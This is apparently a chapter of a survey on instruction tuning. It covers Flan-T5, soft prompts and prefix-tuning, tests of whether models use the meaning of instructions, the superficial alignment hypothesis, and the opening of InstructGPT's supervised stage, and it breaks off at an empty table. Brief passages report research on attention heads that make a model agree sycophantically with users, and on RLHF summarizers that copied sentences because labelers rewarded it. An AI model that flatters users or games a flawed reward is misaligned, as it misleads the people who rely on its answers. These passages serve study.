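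*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compares the two designs at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. Encoder-decoders were far behind on zero-shot and few-shot tasks after pre-training but caught up after instruction tuning. Letting the decoder-only models attend to the prompt in both directions during tuning also improved them greatly, which suggests that two-way attention is a large part of the encoder's advantage. The tuning data included some of the test datasets, such as BoolQ and ANLI, so the results are weaker evidence about unseen tasks.

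FLAN and T0 also differ in the amount of tuning. Wang and colleagues followed T0's procedure and tuned on 13 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as FLAN's 246 million. None of these experiments varied that amount, so they don't show whether it explains the conflict.

### Flan-T5 and the Flan Collection

In 2022 Google researchers combined FLAN's original data with two competing datasets, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions, and added some dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning tasks, for 1,836 tasks in all. They used this collection to tune T5+LM in five sizes, producing the Flan-T5 models.

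*The Flan Collection* comes closest to comparing the data directly, because Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5+LM on each collection separately. They also removed parts of the new collection one at a time. The table shows zero-shot scores on tasks similar to the training data and on two unseen benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (23 difficult tasks).

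| Tuning data | Familiar tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New collection (Flan-T5) | 73.8 | 50.3 | 26.2 |
| Without reversed tasks | 73.8 | 41.7 | 18.4 |
| Without balancing the sources | 71.2 | 45.4 | 15.1 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 72.5 | 47.3 | 27.6 |
| P3 alone | 70.5 | 46.1 | 26.0 |
| FLAN's 2021 data alone | 68.4 | 41.4 | 28.1 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions alone | 50.3 | 35.6 | 10.4 |

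P3 did better than FLAN's data on MMLU and slightly worse on BIG-Bench Hard, which only weakly supports the idea that more varied prompts made the difference. FLAN's data also worked reasonably well on a small model, given that guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 25%. Together with Wang and colleagues' result, this suggests that neither FLAN's data nor its decoder-only design was enough on its own to cause the decline. The cause may have been the combination of the two, the LaMDA models or the training settings.

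The Flan-T5 experiments also cast doubt on Wei and colleagues' proposed explanation that about 40 tasks use up a small model's capacity. Longpre and colleagues trained all five sizes on between 8 and 1,873 tasks. Only the smallest model's MMLU score peaked before the largest task counts. The second smallest, with well under a billion parameters, was still improving at those counts. All five were encoder-decoders, so a decoder-only model might run out of capacity sooner.

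The number of tasks in a collection is a poor measure of its value, however. Super-NaturalInstructions has about 1,600 tasks and P3 has 62, each by its own definition of a task, yet P3 produced much better scores. Adding reversed tasks made no difference on familiar tasks but raised MMLU scores by almost nine points. This is consistent with T0's improvement after Sanh and colleagues included prompts that change the task.

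Training on a mix of zero-shot and few-shot prompts improved performance on both kinds. Including as little as 5% few-shot prompts could noticeably raise zero-shot scores, although Longpre and colleagues had expected a trade-off, particularly in small models. With all of these changes, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored slightly higher on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML-Max, which scored 49.1% and was tuned on a similar set of tasks.

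## Learned prompt vectors against written instructions

FLAN and T0 removed the need for a separate model for each task by training one model to follow written instructions. Other researchers had proposed a different solution in early 2021, leaving the pre-trained model unchanged and training a short sequence of vectors for each task. The sequence is called a soft prompt because it goes before the input, where a written prompt would otherwise be.

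### From words to vectors

A language model first looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers. A written prompt can only use embeddings from that table, but the vectors in a soft prompt can take any values, so a training algorithm can improve them in small steps, as it does with a model's parameters. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, a survey of prompting methods from July 2021, also calls soft prompts "continuous prompts".

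If $v$ stands for the trained vectors, the loss for an input $x$ with the correct response $y$ is

$$L(v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid v, x, y_{<i})$$

This is the supervised fine-tuning loss with $v$ added before the input. For a movie review with the target "positive", the algorithm computes how each number in $v$ affects the probability of "positive" and changes those numbers to raise it. The model's parameters $\theta$ keep their pre-trained values. In instruction tuning, people write the words before $x$, and training changes $\theta$ instead.

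### Where the vectors enter the network

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) wanted to steer GPT-2 and BART without storing a new copy of the model for every task. Written instructions such as "summarize the following table in one sentence" had failed with both models in preliminary experiments, so Li and Liang instead trained vectors for every layer of the network.

At each layer, a token produces two vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens use through attention. Prefix-tuning supplies extra keys and values, as if additional tokens had come before the input. The 345-million-parameter GPT-2 has 24 layers, and each key or value has 1,024 numbers, so each position in the prefix takes 49,152 numbers. Five positions take about 246,000, or 0.07% of the model's parameters.

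One task was to turn restaurant data into sentences, such as "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" into "Starbucks serves coffee." Prefix-tuning scored 69.7 BLEU on this task, and full fine-tuning scored 68.2. On news summaries, prefix-tuning did slightly worse than fine-tuning, with a ROUGE-L score of 35.1 against 37.3. It did better than fine-tuning when data was scarce and on topics absent from training. On new topics in one dataset, prefix-tuning scored 45.6 BLEU and fine-tuning 27.7, although the gap shrank to less than five points with a larger GPT-2.

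*GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, March 2021) introduced P-tuning, which trains vectors only at the input but places them at several points in a template. In "The capital of Britain is ___", for example, it keeps "Britain" and replaces surrounding words with vectors. During training, a small network generates the vectors so that they depend on one another. This network is discarded after training.

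Written prompts can be very sensitive to wording, which motivated work on learned prompt vectors. When Liu and colleagues tested a model's knowledge of where places are, it answered 31.4% correctly with the prompt "[X] is located in which country? [Y]" and 51.1% with "In" added before the answer. On a wider set of facts, an 11-billion-parameter model scored 23.1% with handwritten prompts and 64.2% with P-tuning, which learned prompt vectors while the model stayed frozen. Some of that gain may come from learning which answers are common, since the training facts resembled the test facts.

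On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, Liu and colleagues trained the model together with the vectors, so that version of P-tuning still needs a full copy of the model for each task.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, April 2021) used the simplest design, prompt tuning, which puts one block of trained vectors before the input embeddings and changes nothing else. Li and Liang had tried this on GPT-2, where ten input vectors scored only 62.2 BLEU on the restaurant data, and concluded that it was not expressive enough. But their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and Lester and colleagues found that the method's performance depends heavily on model size.

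### The size of a soft prompt

The 11-billion-parameter T5 represents each token by 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 100 vectors therefore has

$$100 \times 4{,}096 = 409{,}600$$

trained numbers. Full fine-tuning changes all 11.1 billion parameters, about 27,000 times as many. At two bytes per number, the prompt takes up 0.8 megabytes and a copy of the model 22 gigabytes. Ten tasks would need 223 gigabytes with full fine-tuning, but only one copy of the model and 8 megabytes of prompts with prompt tuning.

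Sharing one model also lets a server process requests for different tasks in the same batch by putting the right prompt before each input. Li and Liang suggested training a separate prefix for each user on only that user's data, so that an operator could delete one user's prefix without affecting anyone else.

### Catching up with full fine-tuning

Lester and colleagues trained a separate prompt for each SuperGLUE task, using T5 models with between 77 million and 11 billion parameters. Prompt tuning performed much worse than full fine-tuning on the small models, but the gap closed as model size increased. At 11 billion parameters, prompt tuning matched even the stronger baseline, a T5 model fine-tuned on all the tasks together.

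The prompts for the largest model averaged 90.5 on the development sets. Training five prompts per task and taking a majority vote raised the average to 91.3. On the test sets, few-shot GPT-3 had scored 71.8 and an earlier fine-tuned T5 had scored 89.3, though development and test scores are not directly comparable. On the development sets, a prompt-tuned T5 with 783 million parameters beat few-shot GPT-3, which is more than 220 times larger.

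The largest model was also less sensitive to the prompt's length and starting values. Smaller models usually needed more than one vector, and did better if the vectors started from the embeddings of the answer words. At 11 billion parameters, the starting values made no difference, and even a single vector of 4,096 numbers gave strong results. Such a short prompt could hardly teach a task from scratch, so the model presumably had most of the ability already.

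Freezing the model may also prevent it from learning quirks of one dataset. After training on questions about Wikipedia passages, prompt tuning scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks, while full fine-tuning scored 54.3. Prompt tuning scored higher on four of six such datasets and one or two points lower on the others. All six tested the same task on new kinds of text, so these results don't show how well prompt tuning works on unseen tasks.

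### What a new task requires

| | Soft prompt | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data for a new task | Usually hundreds or thousands of examples | None, once the model is tuned |
| Readability | Vectors with no clear meaning as a sequence | Ordinary language |
| Storage for each new task | 409,600 numbers in the example above | The text of the instruction |
| Unseen task | Someone first has to train a prompt | The model can try at once, with uneven results |
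| Who can set up a new task | Someone with data, computing power and access to the model's internals | Anyone who can describe the task |

Prompt tuning needs less preparation because it works with a model that has only been pre-trained. Instruction tuning first requires dozens of datasets and written templates, which is worthwhile if users keep bringing new tasks. A company that runs the same three classifiers every day gains little from it.

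Training a soft prompt of 100 vectors for BoolQ with the largest T5 took Lester and colleagues almost four hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The prompt works only with the model it was trained for, and a service that accepts only text can't use it.

To interpret the learned prompts, Lester and colleagues looked up the words whose embeddings were closest to each vector. The nearest words often had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Prompts for BoolQ, where about a fifth of the questions are about nature or science, were often close to "science" and "technology". But the words did not form an instruction that a person could read, check or edit.

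### The T5 model behind T0

Lester and colleagues' work on prompt tuning also produced T5+LM, the model that BigScience turned into T0. In the original T5's gap-filling pre-training, every target began with a special marker. Fine-tuning can easily stop the model from producing these markers, but Lester and colleagues suspected that a prompt could not, since it doesn't change the model's parameters. With the original T5, prompt tuning worked well at only two of five sizes. On many tasks, the middle-sized models never learned to output a valid label and scored zero.

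Their remedy was to train T5 further, which produced T5+LM. This took 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as the original pre-training, and they released the adapted models at all sizes. Google's model card describes the change as an improvement for prompt tuning, but it also lists T0++ as a popular model built on the adapted T5.

Lester and colleagues also tried GPT-3's written prompts on the adapted T5, which did far worse than GPT-3 models of similar size. Six months later, Sanh and colleagues published T0, which uses the same base model.

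| Dataset | T5+LM, written prompts | T0, written prompts | T5+LM, soft prompt | Examples used to train the soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 51.8 | 81.2 | 92.6 | 2,490 |
| CB | 33.9 | 78.6 | 99.3 | 250 |
| CoPA | 55.0 | 90.8 | 98.8 | 400 |
| WiC | 50.2 | 57.2 | 76.2 | 5,428 |

Without any examples of these tasks, T0 achieves much of a soft prompt's performance on all of them except WiC, but a soft prompt is clearly better for someone who has the data. The comparison slightly favours soft prompts because Lester and colleagues decided when to stop training using the same development examples that the scores are based on, and Sanh and colleagues did not.

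### Soft prompts on FLAN

Brian Lester also co-wrote the FLAN paper and ran its soft-prompt experiments. Wei and colleagues expected that a model better at following instructions would also perform better with trained vectors. For each SuperGLUE task, they trained ten vectors on FLAN and ten on the untuned LaMDA-PT. They again kept the test task's whole cluster out of FLAN's training.

With 32 training examples per task, soft prompts averaged 63.8 on LaMDA-PT and 78.1 on FLAN. With the full training sets, they averaged 79.2 and 87.4. FLAN with 32 examples came close to LaMDA-PT with the full data. The researchers chose some of the training settings because they worked well for LaMDA-PT, so the settings are unlikely to explain FLAN's lead.

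The paper also has zero-shot scores with written prompts for six of the eight tasks:

| Dataset | LaMDA-PT, written | LaMDA-PT, soft (32) | LaMDA-PT, soft (all data) | FLAN, written | FLAN, soft (32) | FLAN, soft (all data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 81.0 | 55.5 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| CB | 42.9 | 55.4 | 87.5 | 64.1 | 87.5 | 98.2 |
| CoPA | 90.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 94.0 |
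| MultiRC | 60.0 | 65.4 | 78.6 | 74.5 | 76.8 | 83.4 |
| ReCoRD | 87.8 | 78.0 | 84.8 | 67.8 | 80.8 | 85.1 |
| RTE | 73.3 | 52.4 | 82.0 | 78.3 | 83.0 | 91.7 |
| Average | 72.5 | 65.6 | 84.3 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 89.8 |

On the untuned model, a soft prompt trained on 32 examples did worse than a written prompt on four of the six tasks. Accuracy on RTE fell from 73.3% to about chance. On FLAN, a soft prompt trained on the same number of examples did better than the written instructions on every task except BoolQ, though CB and ReCoRD account for most of the average gain.

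One explanation is that FLAN had already learned to answer questions and choose labels, so the vectors had to supply less information. The experiment does not show that the vectors acted like instructions, because FLAN also had extra multitask training, and Wei and colleagues did not test soft prompts on a model trained on the same tasks without instructions.

These results also complicate the claim that prompt tuning catches up with fine-tuning once a model is large enough. With the full training set, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA-PT reached only 54.9% on WiC, where guessing gets 50%. The 11-billion-parameter T5 had reached 76.2%. The T5 prompts were ten times as long and the two models differ in design, so factors other than size evidently matter too.

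### What became of soft prompts

Soft prompts are now uncommon outside research. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that use of prefix-tuning has "significantly declined", and attributes this to poor accuracy and instability on larger models. In its tests on three benchmarks, prefix-tuning did consistently worse than LoRA (low-rank adaptation) with a similar number of added parameters.

LoRA also leaves the original model frozen, but it trains small changes to the model's weight matrices instead of extra inputs. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can represent a change to it as the product of two thin matrices. With a width of eight, these contain 65,536 numbers in total.

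Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) reports that 20,834 model descriptions on the company's site mentioned exactly one lightweight tuning method. Of these, 20,509 (98.4%) mentioned LoRA, and the other 325 were split among all other methods, including soft prompts. The count covers only publicly shared models, so private use could differ.

One practical advantage of LoRA is that developers can add the trained changes to the model's weights before deployment. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a model serving one task then runs at its original speed, whereas a soft prompt takes up space before every input. LoRA can also change the feed-forward layers, which many researchers think store factual knowledge.

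Soft prompts were also used to adapt a model quickly to a new task, and written prompts replaced them for this purpose. Hugging Face's guide to lightweight fine-tuning advises developers to first check whether the model can already do the task with ordinary prompting. Instruction tuning has made that more likely, so many people who might once have trained a soft prompt probably no longer need to train anything.

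Researchers still use soft prompts for more specialized purposes. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) uses them to make a model explore more varied solutions during reinforcement learning. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) uses them as small memories that a model can reuse on later problems, and they did better overall there than prefix-tuning, with fewer trained parameters.

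## Do models use the meaning of their instructions?

FLAN and T0 do better on new tasks after training with written instructions, and the usual explanation is that the models learn to understand the instructions. Sanh and colleagues call this the leading hypothesis and find it in the FLAN, Natural Instructions and GPT-3 papers, among others, but they remain agnostic. They claim only that prompts are a natural format for multitask training and that this training helps on new tasks. The explanation is still common. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026), for example, attributes tuned models' strong zero-shot results to "understanding the instruction".

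A model could get the same scores without using the meaning of its instructions. It might learn only what an answer should look like, such as a single "yes" or "no", and guess the rest. It might already have the skill from pre-training, with tuning only teaching it when to use that skill. Training on many tasks might also help with new ones, with or without instructions. FLAN's ablation is evidence against the last explanation, because training on the same tasks without instructions brought no overall gain.

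To separate these explanations, researchers changed or removed the instructions. A model that uses the meaning of its instructions should do a different task when the instructions describe one.

### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for RTE, a natural language inference (NLI) dataset. Only some of the templates describe the inference task.

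| Template type | Text placed between premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling fish stock for too long |
| Null | Nothing |

ALBERT (235 million parameters), T5+LM and T0 were among the models fine-tuned on a few labelled examples in each template. Most models were given between 4 and 256 examples, and the largest were given 16. GPT-3 instead received 16 examples in its prompt. Every model learned about as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. The models usually did much worse with null templates, which add no text to the input, so they were not simply ignoring the extra text in the other templates.

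In the zero-shot results, which matter more for instruction tuning, only the T0 models did clearly better than chance. Their sensitivity to the prompt grew with size and training data. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about equally well with instructive, misleading and irrelevant templates. The 11-billion-parameter T0 did better with instructive templates than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones, and T0++ did best with instructive templates overall.

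T0++ scored 78% on RTE when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that followed this prompt would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

The answer words mattered more than the template. Trained on 32 examples, ALBERT had a median accuracy 22.2 points higher when "yes" stood for entailment than when "no" did. Misleading templates with "yes" and "no" as answers often beat good templates with "cat" and "dog". This suggests that the models treated two sentences and a yes/no choice as an entailment question, almost regardless of the instructions.

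But people may do the same. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave similar prompts to crowdworkers, each of whom saw only one test item before the control questions. When the text between the premise and hypothesis was a complaint about English inflections, people still gave the correct NLI answer 79% of the time. T0++ and Flan-T5 scored 83%, and GPT-4 scored 75%. Success with irrelevant prompts is therefore poor evidence that models use instructions differently from people.

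People and models responded differently to misleading prompts. Webson and colleagues chose examples for which the misleading question and the NLI question had opposite answers. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, while T0++ gave the NLI answer every time. T0++ had trained on paraphrase detection and not on NLI, so greater familiarity with NLI does not explain its answers. GPT-4 made the same mistake on this prompt, but its behaviour across all the misleading prompts was closer to that of people, with high variance. Each misleading prompt had only five examples, and OpenAI had disclosed too little about GPT-4 to determine whether size, data or further training explained the difference.

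### Guessing in the right format

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions during training as well as testing. They tuned a T5+LM model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has 756 English training tasks and 119 test tasks. In one version, they cut the definition of each classification task down to a list of possible answers and deleted the definitions of most other tasks. The model did almost as well as it did with the full definitions.

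They then compared the tuned model with random guessing among the permitted answers. On classification tasks, tuning with just one training example per task raised the share of valid answers from 27% to 97% and accuracy from about 13% to 43%. Random guessing gets 42.6%, so the whole gain could have come from learning which answers were allowed. With 200 examples per task, accuracy rose to 52%, which guessing cannot explain.

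Failing to follow the answer format can also hide a model's ability. On the same classification tasks, only 65% of T0's answers were valid, and it scored 34.0%, below random guessing. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the permitted answers, it scored 51.3%. Their own model, trained on ten examples per task, scored 47.1% under the same restriction.

The strongest objection to the definition experiment is that each prompt still contained two worked examples, from which the model could infer the task. In the Natural Instructions experiments, BART had done nearly as well with examples alone as with a written description. FLAN and T0 usually had no examples from which to infer the task.

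The type of tuning data also seems to matter. Alpaca is a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 52,000 varied, machine-written instructions and responses. Without further training, it scored 44.4 on the writing tasks with full definitions and 34.8 without them, even though the prompt included an example. On classification tasks, removing the definitions lowered its score by only about three points. So Alpaca did use the definitions, at least on the writing tasks.

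### Larger models use more of the definition

Yin, Vig and colleagues (*Did You Read the Instructions?*, 2023) worked out which parts of a definition a model uses. They sorted the text of every definition in Super-NaturalInstructions into eight categories, such as descriptions of the input and explanations of the labels, then retrained models with some categories removed. The table shows overall ROUGE-L scores on held-out tasks. Every prompt also included two examples.

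| Definition in the prompt | BART-Large, 400M | T5-Large, 770M | T5-XL, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 |
| Full text, words shuffled | 39.7 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| No information about labels | 37.0 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| No description of the input | 39.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Full text | 40.2 | 47.6 | 53.6 |

The full definition added less than two points for the smallest model, about four for the middle one and more than nine for the largest. Therefore, findings on small models may not carry over to large ones. T5-XL also did better when the words were in the right order, so it was using more than isolated keywords.

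Label information mattered most, but this doesn't by itself support the format explanation, because some of that information explains what the labels mean. On classification tasks whose labels had appeared in training, removing the list of labels made no difference, while removing the explanations of the labels lowered performance by 13 points. A word like "yes" can mean different things in different tasks, and the models evidently used the definition to tell which meaning applied.

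Yin and colleagues also deleted 59% of the words in the task definitions given to T5-XL, and the model's score rose from 50.3 to 53.1. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary, but the deletion algorithm used 100 labelled examples of each task to choose what to cut. It was partly optimizing the prompt, and a user with a new task and no data could not do the same.

Many of the instructions given to current models are a harder test, because they are too arbitrary to guess. For instance, a prompt may require certain keywords a set number of times, and a model that only recognized the topic and wrote a typical answer would rarely comply. Models now get near-perfect scores on IFEval, an older benchmark of such constraints. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads one to three harder constraints over a conversation and checks whether the final response meets all of them. The best of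 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48.4%, and the average was 25.1%. Every task was possible, since GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved each one at least once in eight attempts.

Forgetting does not seem to be the main problem. Xu and colleagues found that conversation length had no effect between four and ten turns, and that models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. But most models' success rate with three constraints was only about a third of their rate with one. Letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering raised its score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

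Other recent tests also show that models follow instructions well but not reliably:

- In *FireBench* (2026), which covers business uses, none of 11 leading models scored above 75% overall. The best formatting score was 86.9%, and several strong models scored below 60% on formatting.
- In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 91.3% of general tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 75.2% in all three. Misunderstanding the instruction accounted for 15.6% of cases in which a model failed every attempt.
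- In *MultiVerse* (2026), 30.6% of failed attempts on tasks with added instructions did everything else correctly but broke an instruction. GPT-6 Astra violated only 1.1% of the instructions about when to ask for clarification.

These models show that T0's insensitivity to the meaning of its prompts was not a permanent limit of language models. However, developers have trained them much further than T0, including with reinforcement learning, so their results cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

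### Tuning with few or no instructions

If a model already has the necessary skills, a small amount of tuning should be enough to bring them out. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Most came from forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. The set contains about 750,000 tokens, compared with the 246 million that FLAN trained on, although LIMA went through its data several times.

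Crowdworkers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model also trained on human preferences. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Adding 30 conversations to the training data, hardly enough to teach a model to converse from scratch, raised the share of excellent replies in test dialogues from 45.2% to 76.1%.

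Such results led Zhou and colleagues to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. They acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial models and could give weak answers to adversarial prompts. The comparison also covers general requests, so it provides less evidence about difficult mathematics or other tasks where a good style is not enough.

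*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed the instructions from LIMA's training data and tuned 7-billion-parameter models on the responses alone. The models could still answer instructions, although they had never been trained on instructions paired with responses. A language model compared their answers with those of models tuned on the full data, with a 50% win rate meaning equal quality.

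| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Tuned on responses only | 43.3% |
| Tuned on school mathematics | 23.7% |
| Tuned on poems | 22.9% |
| Tuned on short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Tuned on recipes | 14.6% |
| Tuned on chess games | 2.1% |
| Three handwritten rules, no tuning | 24.4% |

Training on a single kind of task also produced general instruction following, except when the task was chess. A model tuned only to write poems would answer a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose. The three rules gradually raise the probability of ending the response, penalize repeated words, and adjust the probabilities of 15 words or symbols, all without regard to the content of any instruction.

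To explain this, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of instructions with their correct responses. For an instruction $x$ with response $y$, and a response $y'$ to some other instruction, they checked how often

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

The raw Llama-2-7B gave the correct response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. The raw model could already match responses to instructions, but it gave an even higher probability to other text, such as more instructions. Tuning on responses makes answers in general more probable, and the model's existing knowledge then makes the right one more probable than the others.

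These experiments support the view that tuning brings out a skill the model already has, but they do not show that instructions are meaningless to the model. A model tuned only on responses still has to use the words of a request to answer it, and it apparently learned to do so in pre-training.

Llama 2 may already have received some instruction tuning through instructions and responses in its pre-training data. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the test with OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included such data. Tuning on responses alone raised OLMo's win rate from 4.7% to 43.7%. Quality is another limitation, since win rates of around 24% are far above the raw model's but still well short of those from proper instruction tuning. Only one of the three answers printed for the rule-based version was really good.

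### What changes inside the model

Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a tuned model's responses. According to *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), most of the changes they found were in stylistic words, such as transitions. Hewitt and colleagues use a chess analogy to argue that such changes need not be superficial. A weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and the other 5% could still be very hard to get right.

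In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere and Ranka (2026) directly compared how raw and tuned models respond when a prompt contradicts a fact learned in pre-training. They examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, in three model families with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The raw and tuned models used largely the same heads, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82, but tuning changed how strongly each head contributed. The tuned models were also more likely to reject a brief false statement in the prompt, which would be surprising if tuning simply taught models to go along with the user.

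*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B for heads that make the model agree with a user's opinion. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had before tuning. This comparison exaggerates the change because it picks the heads that are strongest after tuning, but the effect across the early heads also rose by about a third.

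Some evidence suggests that instruction tuning makes more than small adjustments. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which tuning changed attention heads to pick up relationships relevant to instructions and shifted the model's internal representations towards user tasks. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) suggests that studies may disagree about how much tuning adds because models differ in their pre-training. Its experiments altered models' internal activity to make them produce analogies. This worked in some models before instruction tuning and in others only afterwards, depending largely on how much instruction data the model had seen in pre-training.

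### A new ability or access to an old one

The superficial alignment hypothesis is difficult to test as long as "knowledge" and "superficial" have no exact meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measurable quantity: how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given performance. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, it is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target using the model:

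$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, all in compressed form. If a raw model needs only a short program to do well, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, so the measured lengths are upper bounds.

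A program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the pre-trained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school mathematics problems, where none of the three pre-trained models had scored above 30% on its own. On IFEval, the best result with the pre-trained Olmo3-7B was 68.5%, compared with 26.6% for a model with random parameters, but it took a program of about three megabytes. For models that had been through the full sequence of later training, which includes more than instruction tuning, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little further difference.

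Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and later training makes it much easier to reach. Critics had objected that scores on many tasks keep rising with more fine-tuning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) had also found that retraining only a model's output layer was not enough for reasoning tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that very high scores may need much more information, and that the output layer is an inefficient place to add it.

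But their own results suggest that later training added some ability as well as improving access. It raised the best IFEval score of the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 from 49.6% to 70.5%. That later training included training data for IFEval and the mathematics test, which may have inflated the effect.

For the tasks in the FLAN and T0 papers, "a new way to reach an old ability" is probably the better description. That description fits translation better than NLI, where tuning helped LaMDA-PT but worked examples had not. Even if most of the skills came from pre-training, reaching many of them through a plain written request still changes what a model can do for its users.

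## The supervised stage of InstructGPT

FLAN and T0 took their tasks from public datasets. OpenAI had another source because it sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets customers send text to a model and get text back. The customers' requests showed what people wanted from a language model but came without good answers to train on, so OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write some. Ouyang and colleagues call the contractors labelers and the answers demonstrations.

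InstructGPT's training has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), GPT-3 trains on prompts paired with demonstrations. FLAN and T0 received the same kind of training with different data.

The other two stages are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model to give higher scores to the responses labelers preferred. The language model then generated responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted it to produce higher-scoring responses. A penalty kept it close to the supervised model, because the reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data. In the final version, which the paper calls InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed some of GPT-3's pre-training text into the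 training to limit declines in performance on other tasks.

### A method from summarization

OpenAI had developed this method in two earlier projects. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on four tasks, including summarizing news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers picked the best of four outputs, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used PPO to optimize GPT-2 against it. For summarization, supervised fine-tuning was optional, and the main models went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

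Those models mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. When Ziegler and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries, the rates fell to 6% and 30%. Yet on Reddit posts, labelers preferred the copying model to this one in 80% of comparisons and to the human-written summaries in 96%. Their instructions were to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers concluded that the labelers had not been judging the kind of quality they wanted the model to learn.

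In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made the supervised model the standard starting point. They fine-tuned models in the style of GPT-3 on Reddit posts whose writers had added their own summaries, then applied the reward model and PPO. They also worked much more closely with the labelers, training them, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. The labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

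InstructGPT built on OpenAI's earlier work on summarization, and four people worked on both papers. It kept the supervised first stage, the penalty for drifting from the supervised model and the chat room for labelers. The supervised stage changed the most. OpenAI had fine-tuned the summarization model on one task, using summaries that Reddit users had already written. InstructGPT had to handle any request a customer might make, so OpenAI needed a wide range of prompts and people to answer them.

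### Labelers write the first prompts

Customers usually gave GPT-3 the start of a document to continue, and rarely sent it plain instructions. The table compares these prompts with ones sent to early InstructGPT models. All are fictional examples that Ouyang and colleagues based on real use.

| Purpose | Prompt for GPT-3 | Prompt for an early InstructGPT model |
|---|---|---|
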